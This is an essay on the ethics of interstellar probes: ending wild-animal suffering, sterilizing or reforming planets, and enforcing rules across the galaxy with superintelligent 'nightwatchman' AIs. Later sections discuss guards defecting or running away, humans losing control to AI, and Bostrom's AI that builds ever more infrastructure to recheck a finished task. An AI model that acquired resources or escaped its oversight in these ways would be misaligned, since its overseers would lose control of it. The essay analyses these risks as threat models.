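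A recent reply, *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), defends interventions that promise large benefits at small ecological risk. According to a summary in Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, the paper proposes calculating the expected gain in welfare, then subtracting a penalty for irreversible damage and another for disturbance, because disturbed ecosystems tend to fill up with fast-breeding animals that die young. It argues that humanity's poor record doesn't settle the matter, since past interventions pursued economic or conservation goals, not animal welfare. It suggests starting with problems such as painful diseases, and running riskier trials on islands or in fenced reserves. Planets are more isolated than islands, so a mission could try a treatment on one world before using it on others.

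Whether intervention is permissible is a separate question. Delon and Purves point out that an agent who intervenes harms the animals that suffer as a result, while an agent who stays away only allows harm. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, an intervention must prevent much more suffering than it causes to be permissible. Pearce answers that inaction can be culpable too. The compassionate civilization's value function does not include this distinction, because it adds up suffering regardless of who caused it. A real civilization, however, might want to reduce suffering only within limits on doing harm.

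Others may object to intervention for different reasons. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering*, observe that conservation has historically focused on species, ecological communities and natural processes rather than individual animals. Someone with those priorities might want to protect an alien predator because it hunts, which is also why Pearce wants to redesign it.

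### Sterilization or reform

A much simpler way to end suffering on a planet is to kill everything on it. On the compassionate civilization's scale, a barren planet and a planet of blissful animals both score zero. Killing everything would cause some suffering, but very little compared with the hundreds of millions of years of it that would be prevented. It also requires less knowledge. Sterilizing a happy planet by mistake would lose nothing by this standard, so a probe would hardly need to recognize suffering before acting.

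Reform can at best meet this goal as well as sterilization does, and is more likely to leave some suffering. Delon and Purves report that nobody can ensure that an engineered trait will persist against natural selection. An animal that feels no pain may leave fewer descendants than a mutant that does, so a reformed planet would need permanent supervision. A sterilized planet might need some too, since life could start again, much as Hartmann feared that the will would create another humanity. But watching for the return of life is easier than managing a whole biosphere.

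Pearce notes the resemblance between his rescue probes and the "berserker probes" of science fiction, which sterilize every world they find. In his talk, he describes the choice as one between "retirement" and "reprogramming", and rejects retirement as politically unacceptable. That is a good reason for a movement that needs allies, but it would not restrain a civilization where everyone agreed with the goal. Pearce associates negative utilitarianism with a future full of intelligent life whose experiences vary between degrees of bliss, but a goal that only counts suffering gives no reason to prefer that future to an empty one.

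A holder of the goal therefore needs some further value to choose reform, though it could be a very small one. A civilization that slightly prefers happy life to no life when suffering is equal would choose a perfect reform over sterilization. To choose an imperfect reform, it must give happy lives enough weight to offset some suffering, or accept a rule against killing. Doubt about its own values could also make it hesitate, because sterilization is irreversible. All these reasons make the mission harder, since the probe has to tell good lives from bad ones.

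### Tomasik's objection

Brian Tomasik, who prioritizes reducing suffering in his own ethics, thinks that what a civilization does at all the other stars is a greater danger than what its probes do to living planets. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a chance of about 70 percent that humans or their descendants will cause more suffering than they prevent if they colonize space. This is a personal judgement and covers only total suffering, not happiness or anything else that might make colonization worthwhile. It also doesn't account for bargains through which people who worry about suffering could make expansion more humane.

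He doubts, for several reasons, that rescue missions would prevent more suffering than space settlement would cause. Nobody has found any aliens to rescue. Any that exist may be bacteria or plants, or may be intelligent without having emotions like ours, although he thinks it moderately likely that intelligent species tend to become conscious. People might refuse to pay for a mission unless it also mined the planets it visited, and environmentalists would want alien habitats left alone. Settlers, however, could spread animals that are already known to suffer, and more planets can probably support life than already do.

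Tomasik expects computers to be a larger source of suffering than animals. A civilization might simulate evolution on millions of planets to predict what aliens are like, or simulate wars to plan for real ones. These simulations might be detailed enough that the simulated creatures could feel pain. Some of the programs that run the civilization's industry might also suffer, if they learn from something like punishment. He adds that the largest source may be one nobody has thought of yet.

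His strongest argument is about energy. He would expect colonization to increase suffering even if every planet in the reachable universe had suffering animals and the colonists were committed to helping them all, because life on a planet captures only a tiny part of its star's light and a civilization could use nearly all of it. On Earth, photosynthesis captures roughly 100 trillion watts, about one 4-trillionth of the Sun's output. If colonists used the whole output of a star like the Sun for computation, they would cause more suffering than the animals had endured, unless the computation produced less than one 4-trillionth as much suffering per watt as life on Earth does.

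Pearce would reply that computers can't suffer at all. If so, the energy argument fails and the only danger is from biological life. But he would have to be extraordinarily certain of this to dismiss the argument. If there were even a one in a billion chance that he is wrong and that computers suffer as much per watt as the living world does, the expected suffering of computers using all of one star's energy would be 4,000 times that of all life on Earth.

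### Arriving before someone else

There might still be a reason to expand if other civilizations would otherwise fill the same region with more suffering. Tomasik thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average technological species, partly because humans are more empathetic than most animals on Earth, and partly because people tend to agree with the morals they grew up with. Suppose colonization by aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering and colonization under human values would cause 0.5. If humans stay home and aliens colonize the region later with probability P, the expected suffering is P units, so expanding leads to less suffering on average when P is above 0.5.

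However, human values might not control the expansion, because competition could distort them or humans could lose control to an artificial intelligence with arbitrary aims. Tomasik gives this a probability Q of 0.5, which he suspects is too low, and assumes that the result would be as bad as colonization by aliens. Expansion then causes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units of suffering on average, so it reduces expected suffering only if aliens would otherwise arrive later with a probability above 75 percent.

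The threshold depends strongly on how much suffering an uncontrolled artificial intelligence would cause. Tomasik also works out a version in which aliens are as likely as humans to lose control of one. If such a machine caused no suffering, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. If it caused 10 units, the threshold would be about 95 percent. He grants that other assumptions could reverse the conclusion. Humans might even be worse than aliens by his standard, since they would tend to create minds like their own, which are more likely to suffer in ways we recognize.

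Tomasik thinks it is hard to argue that P is above 75 percent. Estimates by Sandberg and colleagues partly support him, since they imply a 15 to 61 percent chance that another detectable civilization now exists somewhere in the observable universe. But P also includes civilizations that have yet to arise, and stars will shine for trillions of years.

The threshold can be much lower for the compassionate civilization. If expansion under its control causes h units of suffering, the threshold in the simpler version is Q + h(1 − Q). If it would cause no suffering while in control and had a one in a thousand chance of losing control, it would benefit from arriving first if P were above 0.1 percent. So Tomasik's calculation is a strong argument against expansion by a society like ours, but a weak one against expansion by a compassionate and very reliable society.

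His calculation also leaves out the suffering of wild aliens that nobody rescues. This matters little at the scale he considers, because the suffering on a planet is tiny compared with what a civilization could cause using the full output of a star, but it matters a lot for a mission that uses hardly any energy.

### Weighing harm removed against harm caused

A civilization that cares only about suffering should go to a star if it expects to remove more suffering there than the mission would cause. This is true when p × s × e > h, where p is the chance that the star has suffering creatures, s is how much they suffer, e is the share of that suffering the mission would end, and h is the suffering the mission is expected to cause. A civilization that thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it can multiply h by a number greater than 1. When h is negligible and stars are alike, every visit is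 worth the same amount.

A network of one-kilowatt sentinels, one for each of a galaxy's hundred billion stars, would use 100 trillion watts, about as much as photosynthesis on Earth. Even if the sentinels' computers suffered as much per watt as Earth's living things, the network would cause only about as much suffering as one living planet. It would be worthwhile if it could end the suffering on more than one Earth-like planet in the galaxy. If the galaxy were fully settled, each star would contribute about 4 trillion times as much suffering as a living planet, at the same rate of suffering per watt.

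| | Sentinel using one kilowatt | Settlement using a Sun-like star's full output |
|---|---|---|
| Power, compared with photosynthesis on Earth | One 100-billionth | 4 trillion times |
| Living planets needed to break even, if computers suffer as much per watt as life on Earth | One per 100 billion stars | 4 trillion per star |
| Suffering per watt at which it breaks even, if one star in a million has a living planet | 100,000 times that of life on Earth | One 4-quintillionth of that of life on Earth |

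Energy is a crude measure of suffering, since plants and microbes use most of what photosynthesis captures. But the two columns differ by a factor of 4 × 10²³, which is too large for any plausible correction to close. The energy argument is decisive against full settlement unless computers suffer very little or not at all, but it has almost no force against sentinels that work as intended.

If its purpose changed, a sentinel that can copy itself and build factories could use the whole output of its star. Suppose that its computers suffered a millionth as much per watt as life on Earth. Each runaway sentinel would then cause as much suffering as 4 million living planets. If one star in a million has a living planet, the chance of a runaway would have to be below one in 4 trillion per star for sentinels to prevent more suffering than they cause. In the earlier example of faulty copying, about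 0.3 percent of probes ended up with the wrong purpose. Most of those might do nothing harmful, and neighbouring sentinels might stop the others, but the margin for error is extremely small.

A safer design would use probes that can't copy themselves. The civilization would build them all at home, and each would carry instruments but no factory, so even a faulty one could do little damage. Such a probe could find suffering but not end it, because changing a planet requires an industry. The civilization could then send factories only to the few stars where it had found something. If one star in a million has a living planet, this reduces the number of places where an industry might run out of control by a factor of a million. The test therefore favours inspecting every star but sending factories to very few.

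### Seeding planets with life

Some people want to send probes for the opposite purpose. Directed panspermia is the deliberate seeding of lifeless planets with microbes, in the hope that they will evolve into a full biosphere. *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (Tomasik, 2014) describes the "panbiotic ethics" of the chemist Michael Mautner, who proposes maximizing the total mass of living things multiplied by how long it lasts, in kilogram-years. That goal is insatiable, and seeding any habitable but lifeless planet would advance it, whereas the goal of no suffering is already fully satisfied on such a planet.

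In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Sivula (2022) sets out the case for seeding other planets with life before arguing against it for now. Earth can support life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but planets around some other stars could support it for far longer. If life is valuable in itself and rare in the Galaxy, giving it billions more years would be enormously good, and even a small chance that life is rare would make the attempt worthwhile. There may also be little time to act, because a catastrophe could destroy the only species able to send probes.

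He then considers the chance that the microbes would harm life already on the target planet, and thinks engineers could reduce that risk. Probes could go to newly formed planets, or to planets with oxygen atmospheres, where life might thrive but could not have begun. (Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel, who suggested in 1973 that aliens might have seeded the Earth, also warned against infecting other planets until we know more about how likely they are to have life of their own.)

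Sivula finds the risk of suffering harder to deal with. A trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a season and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000, but only a handful of the young reach adulthood. In a stable population, each pair leaves only two surviving offspring on average, so if animals have many young, most must die early. Many die before they can feel anything, and whether suffering outweighs happiness among wild animals is still disputed. But if it does, a successful seeding mission could produce billions of years of mostly bad lives. Sivula concludes that humanity should abstain from seeding until research has settled more of these questions.

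O'Brien (2021) argues in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* that features of natural selection explain why suffering is so common on Earth, and would predictably make it prevail on a planet seeded with life from Earth. If sentient animals evolved there, the mission would therefore probably have negative value. He also argues, without relying on a sum of good and bad, that those who create sentient beings have duties to them, as parents have to children. Nobody could fulfil those duties to animals that evolve light years away, long after the senders have died.

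A civilization that wants no suffering anywhere can avoid causing this harm without using any resources, by sending no microbes. But other societies could still send them, and a single one that shares Mautner's goal could seed thousands of planets. Because the first civilization cares about all suffering, whoever causes it, it has a reason to watch even lifeless planets in case someone else tries to seed them.

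## Keeping a rule and having it kept everywhere

For many rules, how far a civilization must go depends on whether it wants only to obey the rule itself or wants everyone to obey it. For example, a civilization can refrain from seeding planets without using any resources, but it might need a guard at every star to make sure that nobody else seeds them.

### Honouring and promoting

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described two ways an agent can respect rights. It can treat them as "side constraints", which limit what it may do in pursuit of any goal, or it can adopt a "utilitarianism of rights" and try to minimize the total number of violations, whoever commits them. These approaches conflict when one violation would prevent several others. In Nozick's example, a mob angered by a crime is about to go through part of a town killing and burning, and punishing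 an innocent man would calm it. A utilitarian of rights would punish him, but someone who accepts the side constraint would refuse.

Philip Pettit makes a similar distinction about values in general in his essay *Consequentialism* (1991). Honouring a value means respecting it in one's own conduct, while promoting it means doing whatever produces the most of it overall. A pacifist who refuses to fight honours peace, and someone who fights a small war to prevent a large one promotes it.

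A civilization that honours the rule "no torture" tortures nobody. If its value function is minus the number of times it commits torture, the region D contains only its own acts. It can achieve the maximum of zero at home, and a presence at another star adds nothing. A civilization that promotes the rule counts every act of torture anywhere. Its maximum is also zero, but its reach is universal because torture might be happening at any star.

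Rewriting a constraint as a goal about one's own acts, which Nozick considered a gimmick, changes what the rule permits. A civilization that minimizes its own acts of torture would torture one prisoner today to avoid torturing two tomorrow, which a side constraint forbids. But neither the goal nor the constraint gives the civilization any reason to stop strangers from torturing each other.

A civilization can also combine the two attitudes by trying to reduce torture everywhere while refusing to use torture to do so. Its goal has the same universal scope as a pure promoter's, but it has fewer means of pursuing it. Side constraints do not rule out enforcement. Nozick, following John Locke, thought that people without a government may still defend others and punish wrongdoers. On this view, a civilization that only honours the rule may enforce it around other stars, but the rule does not require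 it to.

Following a rule becomes harder once a civilization launches machines that copy themselves. If a faulty copy tortures someone a million years later, its makers have arguably broken their own rule against torture. They can avoid this by launching nothing or by finding a way to make the copies follow the rule.

### Whose violations matter

A civilization might want to enforce a rule on its own descendants, on anyone who could harm its home, or on everyone. Each aim requires guards at different stars:

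| Who must comply | Where guards are necessary |
|---|---|
| The civilization's own descendants and machines | Every star they settle, and none if they stay at home |
| Anyone who could harm its home | Every star from which the harm could reach home |
| Everyone | Every reachable star where anyone lives or might live later |

A civilization that polices only its descendants can send a guard along with each group of settlers, so enforcement requires no separate journeys. It can ignore every star that the settlers leave alone.

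If the civilization wants to protect its home, the number of guards it needs depends on how far the harm can travel. A weapon with a range of 100 light years could come from any of the roughly 17,000 stars within that distance of the Sun. A harm that travels at the speed of light and never weakens could come from any of the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. Probes at half the speed of light can reach only about an eighth of those galaxies, so they could not guard most of the possible sources. In *From AI to distant probes*, Vinding (2024) imagines probes from Earth that take a particular interest in civilizations approaching their own level of technology, partly to maintain control. Probes with that purpose could ignore torture on a planet with medieval technology.

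A civilization that wants nobody anywhere to commit torture can't ignore other civilizations. It also has to consider species that have not evolved yet, including those around stars that have not formed.

### Why punishment would come too late

The most detailed proposal for policing one's own descendants is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). It starts from a vision in which settlers spread through space and found whatever societies they like, with no common government. Governments on Earth deter crime largely by punishing it afterwards, but this would not work between galaxies. If someone conquered a settled galaxy as far away as Andromeda, the news would take 2.5 million years to arrive here, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light would take another 5 million years to get there. Forethought adds that nobody would have a clear duty to send the fleet. The settlers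 of each neighbouring galaxy would probably prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the fighting to others.

Even if defending a star were much easier than attacking it, so that every society could live behind its own defences, a single rogue system could still do harm in three ways. It could race to seize unclaimed resources, burning up the energy of whole stars to make its probes slightly faster. It could start a process that destroys everything in its path. And it could create suffering on a vast scale inside its own borders, where its defences would prevent anyone from intervening.

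Even if each system is very unlikely to go wrong, somewhere among billions of galaxies one almost certainly will. Forethought therefore wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. If settlers lived at 10²² stars, keeping that number to 0.01 would require the chance of failure at each star, over its entire history, to be at most 1 in 10²⁴.

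### A guard that travels with the settlers

Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that enforces a short universal code. The name comes from Nozick's term for a minimal state that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. The code would require settlers to respect property rights and forbid them from destroying the universe or causing astronomical suffering. They could otherwise live as they wished.

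The nightwatchman would arrive with the first settlers and remain more powerful than anything they built. To ensure this, it might monitor industrial growth and inspect new AI systems, which would have to share its aims or be unable to interfere with it. It would probably also audit how the settlers used their computers and other resources, and stop forbidden projects before they were finished.

The system would spread because no probe could leave a colony without a copy of the nightwatchman. If the first colony had one, so would every colony founded from it, and every colony founded from those. Enforcement would therefore expand as fast as settlement, without anyone directing it from the centre.

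This chain has to begin with the first probe that could cause serious trouble. Forethought says slow probes, or probes that cannot copy themselves, might safely leave earlier, but it would be unwise to send capable settlers first and guards later. A guard travelling at half the speed of light could overtake settlers who had left a century earlier at a tenth of the speed of light, but only 12.5 light years from home. If both travelled at the same speed, the guard could catch up only after the settlers stopped, and by then they might have built defences.

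The nightwatchman could also enforce voluntary agreements. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to run computers that produce blissful experiences for Andy, in Andromeda, and that Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. Earl probably can't tell from a distance what Andy's computers are doing. Even if he could, he would uphold the agreement for about 2 million years before learning that Andy had cheated. A trusted inspector at each end would make such trades possible. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone.

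Legitimate authorities could send the guards new rules. Settlers might vote for another prohibition, or scientists might discover a new way to destroy the universe that every guard should know how to recognize. The guard at the star where somebody first made the discovery would have to recognize the danger unaided, because a warning would come too late. Forethought expects science to be nearly complete before anyone leaves, which would make such warnings unnecessary. It also acknowledges that the expansion of space will eventually put distant settlements beyond the reach of any message.

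### From property rights to a universal code

The idea appears in passing in a supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its writers present as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligent AI but can slow its arrival. In the scenario, the United States and China delay it until 2040.

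The supplement suggests nightwatchmen as one way to enforce property rights, by stopping a colony from sending probes to seize resources that belong to others. Forethought would also have them prevent destruction and suffering. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* had already proposed a similar system for Earth, to prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism, the construction of rival AIs and premature claims to space. The essay compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives Canada to the other major powers in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. The other powers would not have realized how much they were giving up.

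That comparison applies to any property system the guards might enforce. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes the plan as giving people claims to space that they may sell, so those who are already rich could end up owning most of it. The critic accepts that even the poorest would be rich by present standards, but points out that someone with a thousand times the resources could buy a thousand times as many years of life. The supplement considers releasing resources in stages: 10 percent now, 10 percent after a century and 10 percent after a millennium. The critic would go further and either ban sales or leave most of space unallocated. A guard at every star would make whichever arrangement people chose very hard to undo.

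### Lock-in, shared flaws and surveillance

Forethought considers lock-in one of the main drawbacks of its proposal. If the code is too broad or too hard to change, it may prevent moral progress, and if it is too narrow or too easy to change, rogue settlers will find loopholes or rewrite it. The essay recommends long reflection before anyone decides on a final version. A reader replying to *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests adding tests, in which people would increase the resources each person controls tenfold, see what goes wrong, and repeat this several times within the Solar System before anyone leaves it.

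Another drawback is that identical guards would share any flaw. Using different designs would avoid this, but each added design makes it more likely that at least one has a flaw. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that lets settlers break the code. With one design, the chance that every guard fails is 1 percent. With ten independent designs, each guarding a tenth of the stars, the chance that at least one fails is about 9.6 percent. If one failure can destroy everything, the single design is much safer. If the damage stays local, as with suffering, both plans lose 1 percent of the stars on average, but with ten designs all the guards are extremely unlikely to fail together.

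A civilization could instead divide the work at each star among several systems. The earlier night-watchman essay suggests that one system could decide what to do, another check that the decision was within the rules, and a third carry it out. A flaw in one system might then do less damage, provided the others did not share it.

The guards would also have to watch people closely enough to detect anyone building superweapons, launching spacecraft or trying to disable the guards, which might require monitoring every large industrial site. Forethought concedes that this conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy, and says that nobody should trust a present-day government with such power. It expects people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely defined tasks. Without a strong guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code, the writers would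 probably oppose their own proposal.

Such a guarantee would be easier to give for some parts of the code than others. Engineers could define an unauthorized launch in terms of mass, speed and direction, and then try to prove that a guard prevents nothing else. They can't do the same for astronomical suffering without a physical description of suffering. A proof that a guard follows its instructions does not show that the instructions identify the right thing.

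### Harms that spread

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists ten kinds of event that might destroy a civilization spanning a galaxy. The list leaves out nuclear war and asteroid impacts because settlers elsewhere would survive them. Most of the listed dangers can spread. Self-replicating machines could hunt down one civilization after another. Strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact, could pass from planet to planet, although Stone thinks an advanced civilization could probably contain it.

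Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a sufficiently extreme event could tip a tiny region into a lower one, a process called vacuum decay. The region would then grow at almost the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached, and nobody could contain it or see it coming.

Stone guesses a 50 percent chance that physics permits vacuum decay. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that space is unstable in this way at about 90 percent, but the chance that anyone could deliberately trigger the decay at only about 25 percent. It considers triggering it very unlikely with the resources of one solar system. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone's sequel, suggests that an experiment would need at least the energy of a star. If so, a guard could look for enormous projects and ignore ordinary laboratories.

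Vacuum decay makes incomplete enforcement much less valuable. Suppose 10,000 colonies each have a one in a trillion chance per year of triggering it. On average, the first disaster comes after 100 million years. Perfect guards at 5,000 colonies would postpone it by another 100 million years, and guards at 4,000 more would postpone it by a further 800 million. With only one colony unguarded, the average wait would be a trillion years. Each guard adds more time than the one before, even for a civilization that cares only about how many years it survives. If the guards are preventing suffering instead, the first prevents as much on average as the last, as long as the colonies are alike.

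Guards that travel with settlers can't enforce a rule everywhere if aliens exist. An alien civilization could trigger vacuum decay at a star that no settler has visited, and even a civilization that cared only about its home would have a reason to prevent this. Stone therefore requires a governance system to identify emerging alien civilizations and either join or cooperate with them. The system must also know every way to cause a disaster, observe all relevant activity and have the power to stop it. Stone says these requirements "basically describe God", and concludes that if aliens exist, no galactic civilization will last for billions of years. That conclusion assumes that at least one of the dangers is real and that somebody will eventually cause it, which is far from certain for vacuum decay.

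Distance offers some protection. A comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could put some of humanity's descendants permanently out of danger. This works only if the expansion of space carries them away in time. Otherwise, a bubble growing at the speed of light would catch up with them. If a probe travelling at 99 percent of that speed had a million-year head start, the bubble would overtake it in about 99 million years, or sooner if the probe stopped.

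### When the guards could retire

Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has isolated groups of galaxies from one another, because vacuum decay in one group could no longer reach the others. Suppose there are 1,000 such groups, each with a 10 percent chance of eventually triggering vacuum decay. While they are in contact, decay in one would destroy them all, so the chance that they survive is 0.9^1000, which is practically zero. Once they are isolated, 900 of them survive on average.

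Retirement would still leave each region able to destroy itself. One rogue star in the Local Group could destroy everyone else there. A region with billions of independent colonies might need its own guards indefinitely, but guards whose only purpose was to protect other regions would have nothing left to do.

A civilization can't retire its guards against suffering once the expansion of space has separated its regions, because the separation doesn't protect the victims. A torture chamber in an isolated galaxy harms the people in it even if no one else can reach it. Forethought accepts that time-limited guards would not prevent such suffering, but points out that most lives may be lived after the regions have separated, so if the guards retire then, only a small fraction of people will ever live under surveillance. For a civilization that wants no suffering anywhere, the number of later lives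 is a reason to keep the guards, since most potential victims would otherwise have no protection. It would have to install those guards before the regions separated, because it could not send replacements afterwards.

The two prohibitions can also conflict. Stone thinks the most likely motive for deliberately destroying a galaxy is to end astronomical suffering there. The compassionate civilization would have that motive, so a guard against destruction might have to treat that civilization as a threat. Stone considers leaving a "back door" that would permit destruction if the system failed to prevent astronomical suffering. But anyone who could fake evidence of such suffering might also be able to use it.

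### Enforcing a rule against expansion

A civilization can honour the rule "do not expand" by staying at home, but it may have to travel to promote the rule. In *UFOs*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a civilization that promotes it, while explaining how reports of alien spacecraft could conceivably be true. He does not claim that they are true, only that the idea is not crazy.

In Hanson's scenario, life begins about once in every million galaxies. A rock carries it from its first planet, which he calls Eden, to the cluster of young stars where the Sun formed. Life spreads between those stars before they drift apart, and millions of years ago a planet around one of the Sun's siblings produced a civilization. Since the Galaxy looks untouched, Hanson supposes that this civilization has a strong central government that forbids large visible changes, such as colonizing planets or dismantling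 stars. The government might do this to protect nature, to make regulation easier or to preserve its own power. It has sent craft to the stars from that cluster to make sure newcomers follow the same rule. Because it is reluctant to use force, it shows people glimpses of its abilities and hopes they will admire and imitate it.

In this scenario, supporters can enforce the rule without breaking it, because it forbids large changes but allows small outposts. If the rule forbade sending anything to another star, they would be like Nozick's utilitarian of rights, who must commit some violations to prevent others. They also need fewer outposts, because a new civilization can arise only where there is life. The Sun's birth cluster had thousands of stars, so they need to watch thousands instead of 100 billion.

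The enforcers need to be in place early, because expansion is itself a harm that spreads. If a newcomer's probes left home at half the speed of light and the enforcers arrived 1,000 years later, the probes could already have reached any of about 2 million stars.

In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), Duncan Forgan examines whether one civilization could hold the whole Galaxy to a common rule. He tests the "zoo hypothesis", which holds that aliens have agreed to leave Earth alone. A single message from one dissenter would break such an agreement. His simulation scatters civilizations across a ring around the centre of the Galaxy and gives each a starting date and a lifetime. A newcomer joins an older civilization's group if the older one's signals reach it before it develops advanced technology. Forgan reasons that such a newcomer would grow up under the influence of the established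 customs.

Most runs produced several groups. When civilizations lasted about 100,000 years and their starting dates had a standard deviation of 100 million years, nearly every civilization was on its own unless there were more than 300. When the standard deviation was only 1 million years, more than 1,000 civilizations still formed about three groups. With 500 civilizations, a single group required typical lifetimes of more than 250,000 years. Forgan concludes that a single galactic club is possible only if all civilizations last much longer than a million years and arise close together in time, and that one ancient, long-lived civilization would not be enough.

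This last conclusion seems too strong for a civilization that never dies out. The ring is about 65,000 light years across, so the signals of a permanent first civilization would reach every part of it within 65,000 years. Only civilizations that arose before then could escape its influence, and there would be very few of these if starting dates are spread over hundreds of millions of years. An earlier paper, *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony (2011)*, also says that total dominance requires at least one early civilization to last an extremely long time. A network of self-repairing guards might last that long, even if societies rarely do.

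Those who hear about a rule may not obey it, however, and Forgan points out that a group's customs can change as its membership changes. The enforcers may also change their minds. Hanson suggests that their government would give them little freedom to improvise, partly because it feared that the locals might persuade them to expand. A guard that can build factories and copy itself has everything it needs to break the rule. To keep the expected number of defectors below one, the chance that a guard defects must be less than one in 5,000 if the enforcers watch 5,000 sibling stars with one guard at each, and less than one in 100 billion if they watch every star in the Galaxy.

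## Verifying that no threat exists

Before a civilization decides where to post guards, it may want to know whether any threats exist. A threat here means anything around another star that could destroy or seriously harm the civilization, such as an abandoned weapon or a society that is about to build one. The civilization can prove that threats exist by finding one, but a search of one star that finds nothing shows, at best, that the star is harmless.

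### One sighting or a complete search

Karl Popper built a philosophy of science around this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). "There are white ravens" does not specify a place or time, so a single white raven proves it, but no failed search can refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Conversely, one working machine would refute "There is no perpetual motion machine," but nobody can search all of space and time to confirm it.

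Popper compares laws of nature to prohibitions because they rule things out. The conservation of energy, for instance, rules out perpetual motion machines. A none-anywhere goal has the same form, so confirming that it is met everywhere and forever is as hard as verifying a law of nature.

A search of one galaxy is easier, because the number of stars is finite. Popper distinguishes "nobody now living on Earth is more than 8 feet tall" from a law of nature, since someone with enough time could measure everybody. "No star in the Galaxy harbors a threat today" is the same kind of statement. But a civilization that wants to be safe also cares about future threats, which probes cannot observe.

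Searchers also have to know what they are looking for. Popper recalls that every attempt to find the element hafnium failed until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. A fleet with the wrong idea of what a threat looks like could visit every star and wrongly report that no threat exists.

### What an empty star shows

Popper denied that evidence could ever make a scientific theory probable, but he allowed that individual cases might support a conclusion about a finite group. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a galaxy of 100 billion stars contains exactly one threat, which is equally likely to be at any of them. If probes inspect one star and find nothing, the chance that the threat exists falls by about 2.5 trillionths. If they keep finding nothing, it falls to one third after they have inspected half the stars, to about 9 percent after 90 percent of them, and to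 about 1 percent after 99 percent. It reaches zero only when they have inspected every star.

These figures assume that inspections never miss anything. If each inspection has a 10 percent chance of missing a threat, a complete search that finds nothing still leaves about a 9 percent chance that one exists. A second search lowers this to about 1 percent and a third to 0.1 percent, as long as the misses are independent. They might not be, especially if somebody hid the threat. If there is a 1 percent chance that the threat is of a kind the probes cannot detect, repeating the search will never bring the chance of a threat below about 1 percent.

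### Doubting a finished job

An agent can also doubt that it has achieved a much smaller goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the AI cannot rule out that it has false memories or hallucinated the whole job. As long as it gives these possibilities any weight, checking again may have a higher expected value than stopping, so it keeps building equipment to check with. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, makes the same argument with only ten paperclips.

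Doubt about one's observations is easy to confuse with not having observed everything. The AI may still doubt its senses after examining every one of its paperclips in a single warehouse. A civilization searching for threats may trust its probes completely but have billions of stars left to inspect. Infallible senses and memories would let the AI stop, but the civilization would still have to search the remaining stars.

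Effort also affects the two problems differently. Suppose the AI's first count has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and each recount corrects 90 percent of remaining errors, so the chance of an error falls tenfold each time. If the AI values success a trillion times as much as avoiding a recount, it stops after nine recounts.

Now suppose that each of 100 billion stars has a one in 10 billion chance of having a threat, that each threat is as bad as failure would be for the AI, and that a probe can remove any threat it finds. Visiting a star then has an expected gain of one ten-billionth. If each visit carries a penalty of one trillionth, the gain is a hundred times the penalty, for the last star as well as the first. So with a penalty that stops the AI after nine recounts, the civilization would still visit every star.

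Recounting does not remove every doubt. If the AI is hallucinating, it may hallucinate its recounts too. In that case recounting does not help, so the AI has no reason to do it, but it might still want to build a second, independent mind to examine the first. A small penalty therefore makes endless checking much less likely but does not rule it out.

### Competing aims, haste and deadlines

Bostrom's earlier version of the argument, about an agent that wants 32 paperclips, assumes that the agent has nothing better to do. People usually have something better to do, so they check the front door once or twice and leave. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow points out more generally that a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than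 the money.

Competing aims keep an AI from checking endlessly only while they remain unsatisfied. An AI that wants a Vermeer and a Stradivarius could, once it owns both, spend the rest of time testing them for forgery. An insatiable aim would always give it something better to do, but would also give it a reason to gather resources. A better safeguard is an aim that conflicts with gathering resources, such as preserving wild places.

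Competing aims do less to limit a search of the stars. A one-tonne probe takes almost no resources from a civilization's other projects, and searching each new star is worth as much as searching the last. An aim such as leaving other worlds untouched could stop the search, because the probe's presence would conflict with it, however few resources the probe used.

Gallow also imagines a superintelligent AI called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia has no reason to hoard resources or improve her own mind, because that would delay the milk. Once she has delivered it, however, she no longer needs to hurry and could turn the Earth into equipment for confirming the delivery. This possibility is consistent with Gallow's main conclusion, which concerns how often an AI would behave this way. He finds that if a superintelligence's desires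 were chosen at random, we should not give better than even odds that it would make choices that promote resource acquisition.

An agent in a hurry to inspect 100 billion stars has a reason to build an industry first, because that is the quickest way to do it, whereas building one would delay getting a quart of milk. In Nicholson and Forgan's simulation, letting probes copy themselves shortened the search by a factor of up to about a thousand.

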